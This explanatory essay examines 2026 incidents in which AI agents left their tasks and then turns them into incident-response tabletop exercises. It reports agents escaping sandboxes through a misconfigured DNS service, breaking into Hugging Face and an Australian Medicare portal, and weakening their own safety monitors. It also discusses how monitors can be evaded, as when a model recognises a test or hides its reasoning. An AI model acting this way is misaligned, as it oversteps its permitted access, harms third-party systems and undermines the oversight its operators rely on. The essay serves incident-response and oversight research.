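OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before customers can use it. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model behaves, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. Later it relies more on the model's own training, because an agent that does practical work needs wider access. These reviews would come earlier than the launch review that OpenAI changed after the GPT-4o episode. One weakness is that the company says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions,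 which doesn't tell outsiders when the group has to be involved.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that after identifying a failure, the company often writes a fixed set of tasks to check whether later models repeat it. Its tests of GPT-6.2 include whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, as hundreds did in July. A good score is only indirect evidence, since a model may recognise the test. OpenAI expected models that recognise a test to behave better in it than in real use, but in one study the models most inclined to reason about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in tests.

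### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, but by a different route. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular, an outside company testing them, had given the models internet access by mistake. OpenAI disclosed a similar case involving the same company. Better isolation inside a developer's own research clusters would have prevented neither case, so a revised safety plan also has to cover contractors.

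Anthropic has since commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. It also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5% of runs in adversarial tests where it could not complete the task any other way. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, but the test design is sensible because impossible tasks helped to cause the July attack.

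Some precautions at AI companies weren't prompted by incidents. OpenAI describes its pause as time to work on safety and security, but Anthropic said its six-week delay to the first stage of training for new models was unrelated to any incident. That delay may well be prudent, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic learned from a failure. Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents, but a disclosure alone doesn't show whether a company changed its plans.

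### Replaying the July attack

In an incident replay, engineers run the recorded activity of a past incident through new safeguards to see whether the safeguards would have caught it. OpenAI did this with the July attack. Business Today reports that in the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The July timeline suggests a gap of over two days between the agents reaching the internet and taking data from Hugging Face, so OpenAI either gave a conservative figure or counted from a different step.

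The replay shows that the recordings contained warning signs the monitors can detect. Thirty hours would also be ample time to stop a test. But no such monitors were running in July, so the replay compares the new system with no monitoring. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a forum commentary, argues that the monitoring OpenAI routinely applied to its products would have caught the attack. If so, most of the benefit came from switching monitoring on, and the new layers may have added little. OpenAI could test this by running the recordings through the monitors it had in June.

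Hindsight is another problem, because people who design a monitor after studying an attack will naturally look for that attack's features, even if they try to keep the design general. A harder test would use an incident the designers had never seen, perhaps from another organisation. AISI's 122 recorded runs would be a good candidate, especially as some of the misconduct in them involved deceiving people rather than breaking into servers.

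A replay also needs a companion test on harmless activity, because a monitor that flagged everything would have passed this replay. Suppose one run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous run but wrongly flags one safe run in 1,000. In a million runs, it would raise 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff who spent half an hour on each would need more than 500 hours, and they might well stop taking alarms seriously. OpenAI's later layers are partly there to filter out false alarms, but the replay result alone doesn't show how many still reach a person.

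Misbehaviour that the probes miss is harder to measure than false alarms. OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer of review because it is still checking whether its probes notice unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes miss a behaviour that occurs *n* times, and each case is selected independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That chance is 5% for a single event and about 95% for behaviour that occurs 59 times. The sample is therefore a good way to discover a common blind spot, but it would probably miss a rare disaster.

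Recorded agents also can't react to the safeguards. A live agent might notice that it was being observed and change its tactics or hide its reasoning. OpenAI partly addresses this with a different kind of test, in which a model continues from a point in a real session while a second model simulates the responses of its tools. The first model can then act differently than in the original session, although mistakes in the simulation may reveal that the session is artificial.

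A replay also doesn't test what people do after an alarm. OpenAI told The Tribune's news agency that the warning would have given its responders time to interrupt the activity. That seems likely, although its staff had overlooked warnings before the attack.

### The September escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up the internet address for a name such as example.com. OpenAI said the model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

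The table compares this with the July attack and its replay.

| | July attack | Replay of the July attack | September escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Cyber evaluation | Recording of that evaluation | Training task |
| Monitors for misbehaviour | Off | On | On |
| Time from escape to detection | About 12 days before OpenAI recognised its own agents' attack | About 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
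| Human response | Hugging Face locked the agents out before OpenAI knew | Not tested | Review began three minutes after the alert |

The September case is better evidence than the replay because engineers could not have tuned the monitors to this escape in advance, and someone had to read the alert and act on it. The escape was also detected faster than the summer incidents disclosed by early August. Transformer found that those had all taken at least several days to detect, and some had taken weeks or months.

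It is less clear how much the lessons from July helped. The September model was in training, and OpenAI's monitoring had already concentrated on its most advanced training runs before July, so the older monitors might also have caught this escape. The 15-minute figure also describes an escape that the monitors noticed. A missed escape would have no detection time, so even many fast alerts would not show how often the monitors fail.

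The escape is also evidence against the new isolation measures. In August, OpenAI said it was introducing controls under which a single compromised component would not be enough to open access to the internet. About a month later, a model escaped through a configuration error. The affected system may not have had the new controls yet, because OpenAI had only begun to introduce them, but the case supports OpenAI's later view that it should not rely on isolation alone.

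Safety monitors can themselves fail. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. This happened twice, on 3 and 6 October, days after training resumed. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* adds that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned that monitoring based on written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

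The Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that the companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. Such counts can't settle whether the revisions worked, because part of any increase may reflect wider monitoring. The time it takes to detect an escape and the severity of successful escapes are better measures, provided that someone outside the company can check them.

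### What outsiders have tested

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test of how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitors. From 21 July to 11 August, two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's code, the instructions given to its monitors and its internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen employees.

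METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent monitoring and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Finds Gaps in OpenAI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affect its production safeguards. METR has not evaluated that claim.

The exercise covered the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July. It did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was making at the time, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether those changes helped. Two outsiders with enough access found new faults in three weeks, which is a good reason to repeat the exercise on the expanded system.

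More outside work is on the way. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Its assessment shows what the parts of a safety case might look like, because it tests four separate claims:

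- Training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not provoke them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo will publish its conclusions and can say which questions it was unable to assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. That criticism seems fair, but assessors who can publish an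 unfavourable conclusion are still a clear improvement on a claim that nobody outside OpenAI has checked.

### When prevention fails

Most of these revisions aim to prevent a failure or to catch it inside one company. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect how developers, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if it failed. He wants companies to keep up their prevention work, but argues that even highly reliable prevention will eventually let something through, and that the people involved would then be having crucial conversations for the first time.

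Mengesha blames incentives for this neglect. A developer that slows a product down or keeps emergency capacity on standby pays for it alone, while everyone benefits. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. He cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players together had to contribute enough to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. He thinks AI companies are in a similar position because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and don't know what their rivals would do.

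The July attack supports his diagnosis, because OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to realise that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI might have found the connection three days sooner if the major developers had agreed to each search their own tests, within 24 hours, for connections to any company that reported an intrusion by AI agents. A faster internal alarm makes such an agreement less necessary in most cases, but the agreement would be most useful when that alarm fails.

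Mengesha proposes preparing such responses through a registry run by a public authority. The authority would publish crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Its staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. A company might also put up a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when the trigger in its plan occurred. Other fields offer partial models. International health rules require countries to report certain threats within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for rating how serious an event is.

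OpenAI's revisions address part of the criticism. Control Room, the duty to pause after an unresolved alert and the several layers of protection are all based on the assumption that some safeguards will fail. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI also promised to centralise its incident response. However, these arrangements are internal and do not specify whom OpenAI should call when an agent enters someone else's systems, or what the owner of those systems should then do.

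OpenAI has taken a small step towards coordination by reporting more of its models' misbehaviour. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes six newly disclosed cases and a plan to work with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators on criteria for disclosure. Another developer could use such a report to look for the same fault in its own models. The report would be less useful during an attack, when the people affected need a contact and an agreed procedure.

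Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared safety standards. They said the company had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is close to Mengesha's explanation of why companies underinvest. Their proposal would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing agreed levels of capability. It does not say who would enforce these limits, and it again deals mostly with prevention. Mengesha's criticism therefore still applies to OpenAI's revisions, though less strongly than it did before July.

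His remedy is untested. He supports it with theory and comparisons with other fields, and he acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans that they lack the capacity or intention to carry out. A registry could even make matters worse if regulators mistook a filed plan for real preparation. Even his minimal version therefore includes regular tabletop exercises, in which a company would have to use its plan in front of the people who depend on it.

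## How is a past incident turned into a tabletop exercise?

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), the US federal government's general guidance on designing and judging exercises, divides them into discussion-based exercises, in which participants talk through their actions, and operations-based exercises, in which they carry them out.

Tabletop exercises are discussion-based, like seminars, workshops and games. They are good at exposing disagreements about who decides, what a plan means and whom to tell, and they need little more than a room and a few hours. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute exercise in which participants face decisions about a fictional AI system. But a tabletop can't show whether an emergency shutdown works, because participants only discuss the shutdown and don't carry it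 out.

HSEEP's operations-based exercises come in three sizes:

- A drill tests a single task, usually in one organisation, such as cancelling a stolen password or reaching a duty officer at 3 a.m.
- A functional exercise tests several connected tasks in real time. Staff use their normal phones and software, but the organisers simulate the emergency and any movement of people or equipment.
- A full-scale exercise involves real people and equipment, usually from several organisations. A developer might shut down a computing cluster while an agency moves a public service to its backup.

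The types of exercise work well in sequence. A tabletop might reveal that nobody knows who can stop a test at the weekend. Once the company has settled that, a drill can measure how long the stop takes.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding the figure. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia that covers the country's universal health insurance scheme.

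The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and source code, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

The Australian parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct most of the following timeline, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

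- 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US): The agent broke into the portal.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. It found the case while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack.
- 1 September: Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.
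- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email during a daily check.
- 15 September: They confirmed the vulnerability. The agency also reported the case to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.
- About 19 September: The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach, nine days after the email.
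- 24 September: The government made it public.

The widely quoted delay of 84 days runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, it is 83 days. The difference hardly matters for judging OpenAI, but an exercise that involves two continents needs a timeline in one time zone, or participants will waste time arguing about what happened first.

Splitting the delay into three parts is more useful. For about 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. For at least 29 more days, it knew but did not tell Services Australia. The news then took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office. Better monitoring could shorten the first period but not the other two.

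The first notice also contained a serious error. OpenAI said in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that trusted the email would have had less reason to change its passwords quickly.

A designer needs this kind of detail, but a short record may not include it. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page describes the break-in and mentions that OpenAI notified the government, but leaves out the delay and the inbox. Someone working from that entry alone would probably write an exercise about hacking and miss the failure to communicate.

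### Choosing a decision and setting objectives

A designer should start with a decision that someone made badly or too late, which may not be the most dramatic moment of the incident. The break-in offers little to discuss, because no person at OpenAI or Services Australia knew it was happening. Mid-August is a better starting point, because OpenAI's staff knew enough by then to warn the agency and did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed the affected parties much earlier, and OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

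The next step is to turn the decision into objectives. HSEEP recommends objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, one objective could be that within 24 hours of finding signs of a breach, the developer will reach a named security officer at the affected organisation and confirm that the officer has understood the warning. "Improve communication with governments" is too vague. Two or three specific objectives are enough for a two-hour exercise.

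An objective can also come from a draft plan. CISA used its second AI tabletop to test a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

Plans for a loss of control over AI are another source. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes two frameworks that the research organisation RAND published in 2025. Somani and colleagues emphasise organisational readiness and coordination among many parties, while Boudreaux and colleagues concentrate on the institutions and governance that a response would need. Gruetzemacher finds that work in this field generally covers the same steps, and each of them supplies a question for an exercise based on the Medicare case:

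- Detection: Who notices that an agent has left its task, the developer or the owner of the website?
- Verification: How do they establish that the warning is genuine and which agent was responsible?
- Containment: Who can stop the agent and close its way in?
- Neutralisation: What could still do damage after the agent has stopped, such as a stolen password or a file it left behind?
- Recovery: Who decides when the website and the agent can run again?

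These plans are meant for far worse events. Gruetzemacher uses a definition in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have struggled to end the Medicare run had it known about it. The steps still apply on a smaller scale, although their relative importance changes. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, but both took far too long in the Medicare case. An exercise based on that case should therefore give them plenty of time.

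His distinction between two kinds of containment also helps in choosing the type of exercise. For accidental losses of control, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically, as when a stock exchange halts trading. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he recommends measures that people authorise and escalate step by step. A tabletop suits escalation because people have to agree on each step. An automatic circuit breaker needs a technical test because discussion can't establish whether it will trip.

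The steps don't treat notifying the victim separately, though notification was the main failure in the Medicare case. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US guidance of October 2026 advises developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders.

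### Who should take part

The participants should be the people who would handle the real event, including the less senior ones. The developer should send someone who can stop an agent, someone who can read its logs, a lawyer and whoever deals with foreign governments. The agency should send the owner of the affected service and a person who reads the security inbox. A chief information security officer may know the official procedure but not know that staff check the inbox only once a day and that it attracts hoaxes. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, acknowledged both problems.

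A regulator should take part in the exercise even if it has few legal powers, because it may have to warn other organisations. Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. In a country without one, the national cybersecurity centre could take part instead.

Organisations that might become victims are the easiest participants to overlook. The security executive writing in TechRadar found that about half of the disclosed cases of unauthorised agent actions had reached an outside party, and that none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The outside parties included a health statistics portal and a security company. Such organisations may never receive guidance written for AI developers, and may see no reason to attend an exercise about AI.

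The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major attack similar to the Australian breach "likely, if not inevitable", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports, which gives public bodies a reason to rehearse one. A potential victim can begin by checking whether its plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what customers are owed. This question comes from a checklist by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. But OpenAI did not have to be a vendor to Services Australia for its agent to break in, so the plan should also cover a developer with which the organisation has no contract and whose staff it has never met.

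### What to keep and what to change

An exercise should keep the conditions that made the original decision hard, including bad timing and missing information. OpenAI's email arrived in the middle of the night in Australia, and a weekend interrupted Services Australia's checks. OpenAI had a record of its agent's actions, while Services Australia had the server and knew what was on it. Participants should therefore receive different facts and have to ask one another for the rest, because giving everyone the same complete briefing would remove much of the original problem.

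The exercise should also preserve the uncertainty about who had authority to act. OpenAI's legal and security teams worked on the email, and its chief executive had met the deputy prime minister nine days earlier. Several parts of the company could have told Australia, and each might have assumed it was another's job. A scenario can recreate this by giving the first evidence to an engineer who has no authority to contact a government.

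The exercise can leave out other details, such as how the email was written. Antena 3 reports that OpenAI's teams used AI to write parts of it, though people checked the final version. This caused some embarrassment because Kwon had told the hearing that he did not think they had used AI. But the email would have been just as late, and would have gone to the same inbox, if a person had written it all.

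The designer then has to change enough that participants can't just repeat the lesson from the news. Anyone who has read about the Medicare case knows that OpenAI should have phoned sooner. Changing the country and the type of agency makes the story less familiar but leaves that answer the same. A better variation adds a reason to hesitate, such as other agencies using the same software and not yet having fixed the flaw. Telling the victim quickly is still right, but a public announcement could now help criminals attack the other agencies. Participants have to consider private warning and public disclosure separately, which they could treat as one decision in the original case.

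This conflict is realistic. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. Those reasons may justify delaying publication, but not delaying a warning to the victim.

Participants from the developer may also object that the original failure could not happen again. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review. The designer can avoid this objection by setting the breach in a run that predates that monitoring. OpenAI's review covered billions of past runs, so a late discovery is still plausible.

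### A two-hour exercise

This exercise is an illustration, and its target times are suggestions, not official standards. In the scenario, an AI developer discovers that one of its agents broke into a foreign transport agency's website six weeks earlier while researching road accidents. Teams representing the developer, the agency and a regulator sit at separate tables. Facilitators play everyone else, including a duty officer, a contractor and a reporter.

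The first 10 minutes are for a briefing, the next 90 for the injects and the last 20 for the debrief.

| Start | Inject | Decision it forces | Measure and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Developer only: old logs suggest that an agent ran commands on the transport agency's server, but parts of the logs are missing. | Should the developer warn the agency now or investigate first? | The team names the person who decides, who commits to a warning within 24 hours of discovery. Target: 10 minutes |
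| 0:25 | Developer only: the agency's website lists only a public inbox. It is Friday evening there, before a holiday. | Whom should the developer contact, and how can it confirm that they understand? | The duty officer receives the warning and repeats the main facts correctly. Target: 10 minutes |
| 0:40 | Agency only: the duty officer suspects a hoax. The server's logs will expire in four days. | How can the agency check the warning, and should the website stay online meanwhile? | The team verifies the sender through a contact it found itself, orders staff to save the logs and decides whether to close the site. Target: 10 minutes |
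| 0:55 | Developer first: the agent copied a password that also opens a contractor's system. The first warning said it had copied none. | Who corrects the warning, tells the contractor and cancels the password? | The agency and contractor both have the corrected facts, and a named person has ordered the cancellation. Target: 10 minutes |
| 1:10 | Regulator only: a reporter will publish the story in an hour. Other agencies use the same software and have not fixed the flaw. | Whom must the regulator warn, and what can it say in public? | The regulator warns the other agencies before it approves a statement, which leaves out how the attack worked. Target: 12 minutes |
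| 1:25 | Developer first: a monitor shows another agent trying to enter a hospital's website at this moment. | Should the developer stop one agent or all similar work, and who can restart it? | The developer orders a stop within 3 minutes. All teams agree on conditions for restarting within 15 minutes |

The injects should respond to what participants do. If the developer only sends an email at 0:25, the facilitator can tell the agency at 0:40 that its staff found the message on Tuesday morning, after the holiday. The agency would then have to deal with logs that are about to expire. If the developer's team is stuck, the facilitator should record the missed target and continue the scenario, or the other teams will spend most of the two hours waiting.

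The password inject tests whether each team knows what the others can and can't control. According to TechRadar, the US guidance advises a developer to cancel the exposed credentials it controls, so the victim has to cancel the rest. In this scenario, the developer found the problem, but only the contractor can change the password. Responders may also have to look beyond one machine. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services, ExecutiveGov reports.

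The hospital inject adds a second emergency before the teams have finished with the first. The SANS checklist suggests practising for two or more serious incidents in the same week, which makes sense because both may need the same few experts. The inject also tests whether the developer can stop an attack in progress, which OpenAI missed a chance to do in June.

### Measuring the result and assigning changes

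Each team needs an evaluator who takes no part in the discussion. Evaluators record when the team received an inject, when it made a decision, who made it and what information that person relied on. They should agree beforehand on what counts as success, or they may give a confident team credit for a poor decision. Speed alone is a bad measure, since a developer that sends an inaccurate warning in two minutes has not done better than one that sends an accurate warning in nine.

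HSEEP has four ratings for how well a task was performed, from "without challenges" to "unable to be performed". Each rating should come with evidence. A rating of "some challenges" is much less useful to a manager than a note that the developer's team spent seven minutes looking for a phone number and then called the agency's press office.

The target times measure only what happens during the exercise. A team that argues for 15 minutes about who may send a warning has a problem that could cause days of delay in a real incident. If the team agrees in four minutes, the organisers learn that its members understand the plan, but not whether its lawyers would approve a real warning within 24 hours.

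Evaluators should also note questions that nobody asked. OpenAI's review eventually identified activity involving four Australian government bodies. In the exercise, a good developer team would ask early whether the agent had visited other websites, without being prompted by an inject.

The debrief should follow immediately, while people still remember why they acted as they did. HSEEP calls this a "hot wash". In this exercise, the facilitator could start by showing all three teams one timeline of what each team knew. The agency might then learn that the developer had found the copied password 10 minutes before mentioning it, and the developer could explain that it was waiting for a lawyer. The aim is to find the rule or missing contact that caused the delay. If participants expect their managers to use the exercise against them, they will probably describe the official procedure instead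 of what they would actually do.

The organisers then write an after-action report and assign corrective actions, which under HSEEP go in an improvement plan. Suppose the developer's team could not find anyone at the transport agency to call. The agency's head of security might agree to publish a phone number, staffed day and night, by 31 January. The developer's head of security might agree to authorise the duty engineer, by the same date, to send a first warning without waiting for legal approval.

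An organiser can test both changes with an unannounced drill. One night in February, they could give the duty engineer a fictional log and time how long it takes for someone at the agency to answer the phone and repeat the warning correctly.

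## What have AI crisis exercises found so far?

In June 2024, the US government and AI companies held their first joint exercise on a cyberattack involving an important AI system. CISA ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and other governments. More than 50 AI experts met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and spent four hours on a fictional attack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists the participating companies, which included OpenAI, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, and AI security specialists such as HiddenLayer.

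CISA kept the scenario private at the time, as is normal for a tabletop exercise, but it has since published scenarios from its exercises. Clayton Romans, the collaborative's associate director, told Axios that this scenario covered "threats we are seeing now". That suggests the designers drew on real attacks, but it doesn't show that they recreated a particular incident.

The most useful result was modest. Romans said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in the government. Such a contact list only helps with the organisations on it. OpenAI took part in the exercise, but two years later it sent its warning about the Medicare breach to an Australian inbox meant for tips from the public.

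Romans also wanted newer and more experienced AI companies to leave the exercise with a common vocabulary, according to FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. Any common vocabulary they developed hadn't spread far by May 2026, when people at NIST's workshop on incident management were still asking for consistent terms.

### What reached CISA's playbook

CISA planned a playbook for AI security incidents before the first exercise, so the exercise wasn't the reason for creating one. Accounts from June 2024 differ on whether a second exercise would come before or after the playbook's publication. CISA ultimately used the second exercise to test a draft, which was the better order because participants could still get the text changed.

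The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* came out in January 2025. CISA says about 150 AI specialists who took part in the two exercises helped shape it.

Information sharing is the easiest subject to trace from the exercises to the playbook. CISA wanted to find out what companies and governments could usefully tell each other during an AI incident, and the playbook explains how AI providers, developers and the organisations that adopt their systems can share such information voluntarily. CISA also set out to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage attack and to find weak points in their plans, but it's harder to tell what became of that work. An outsider would need the draft, the final text and an after-action report to tell which passages the exercises changed and which CISA would have written anyway.

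The exercises also reflected the worries of 2024, when planners mainly thought of an AI system as something hackers might attack. In July 2026, the AI agents were the attackers, and the company running them didn't know. CISA, NIST and the NSA addressed that problem in their October guidance, which *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes as a set of ten voluntary practices. Organisations would still have to rehearse those practices.

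### RAND's crisis games

RAND has run many more exercises than CISA, on much larger crises. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can. RAND calls the format "Day After AGI" and publishes the results in after-action reports. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each scenario has to be both an immediate crisis for US national or economic security and a sign that a much more powerful kind of AI is on the way. Someone playing the president's national security adviser leads the discussion.

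Seven of these games used a scenario called Societal Warfare. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on them, they took place between June 2025 and April 2026 and lasted two hours each. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that discusses security policy before the president decides.

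In the scenario, China runs an information campaign inside the United States that exploits anger about losing jobs to AI and fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled with attribution (establishing who was responsible). They couldn't easily tell protest from foreign influence, or an isolated hack from part of a larger operation, so they had trouble making decisions in time to help.

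The right response depends on who is responsible. The police can handle local protesters who cut the power to a data centre, but if a foreign government paid the protesters, diplomats and perhaps the armed forces become involved. A committee that waits for certainty gives the attacker more time, but one that acts on a guess may punish the wrong country.

The players also saw gaps between levels of government. State and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, without a clear channel to federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved. The players thought joint attribution with allies would help but found few arrangements for it. RAND recommends naming a clear lead for responding to campaigns that cross jurisdictions and giving the government better information about what AI developers are building.

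One of RAND's conclusions, based on what players found, is that hostile messages succeeded because the public already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. That may be true, but a two-hour game with a simulated committee can't establish it, because the players were acting as senior officials and could only predict how the public would react. A survey or an experiment with ordinary people could test the claim.

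RAND also drew together the results of 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. People sometimes describe these as games about losing control of AI, but their five scenarios cover more than that:

- Business and Civil Society
- Cyber Surprise
- European Energy
- Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula
- Remote Control

In each game, AGI advances faster than governments can manage it, and the players propose both immediate and longer-term responses. RAND combined the players' views on what governments and companies should have ready in case technical control, the economy and public trust are all failing at once. A problem that comes up in several scenarios is less likely to depend on the details of one storyline. But an energy dispute in Korea and a sudden cyberattack need different experts, so the shared recommendations may be too general for either group to rehearse.

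*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of Robot Insurgency, an earlier scenario with a narrower focus. In these runs, a simulated Principals Committee recommended a response for the US government.

### A possible loss of control in Washington

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a smaller simulation on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, then infrastructure weaknesses, and then hints that China might have achieved AGI. Participants played US government bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, or foreign governments.

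Participants had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the problem. They had incomplete information, and different agencies wanted different things.

One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. That seems too strong, because CISA had published its playbook for sharing information about cyberattacks three months earlier. But a government would have to do more than share information if a laboratory lost control of a model, so his complaint is fairer if it refers to the rest of the response. Huang also doubted that any plan could cover every scenario. The institute said it would use the results in its next phase of research on loss of control and human oversight.

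### Three European sessions

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The designers based the exercises on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence about AI risks, rather than on a single recorded incident.

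In the first of two turns, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so ministers can put pressure on the company. But if they do, they have to admit a failure of their own and damage a business they have called strategically important.

The second turn removes that leverage. A competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. The model is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A government can't solve the problem by pressuring one company once criminals have their own copies. This is clever design because a team that relied on pressure in the first turn has to find another answer in the second.

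Officials in these sessions spent time arguing about whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding to it. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency response. For example, a country might decide that its crisis committee must meet within two hours if AI-enabled attacks interrupt emergency care at three hospitals in one day. This threshold would settle the question in clear cases, but it wouldn't help with an attack on something planners hadn't thought to include.

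The officials also had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, with no reliable way to check its assessment of its model. They suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. AISI helped develop the exercise and evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in a call for independent evaluation. However, the error in OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach also supports that conclusion.

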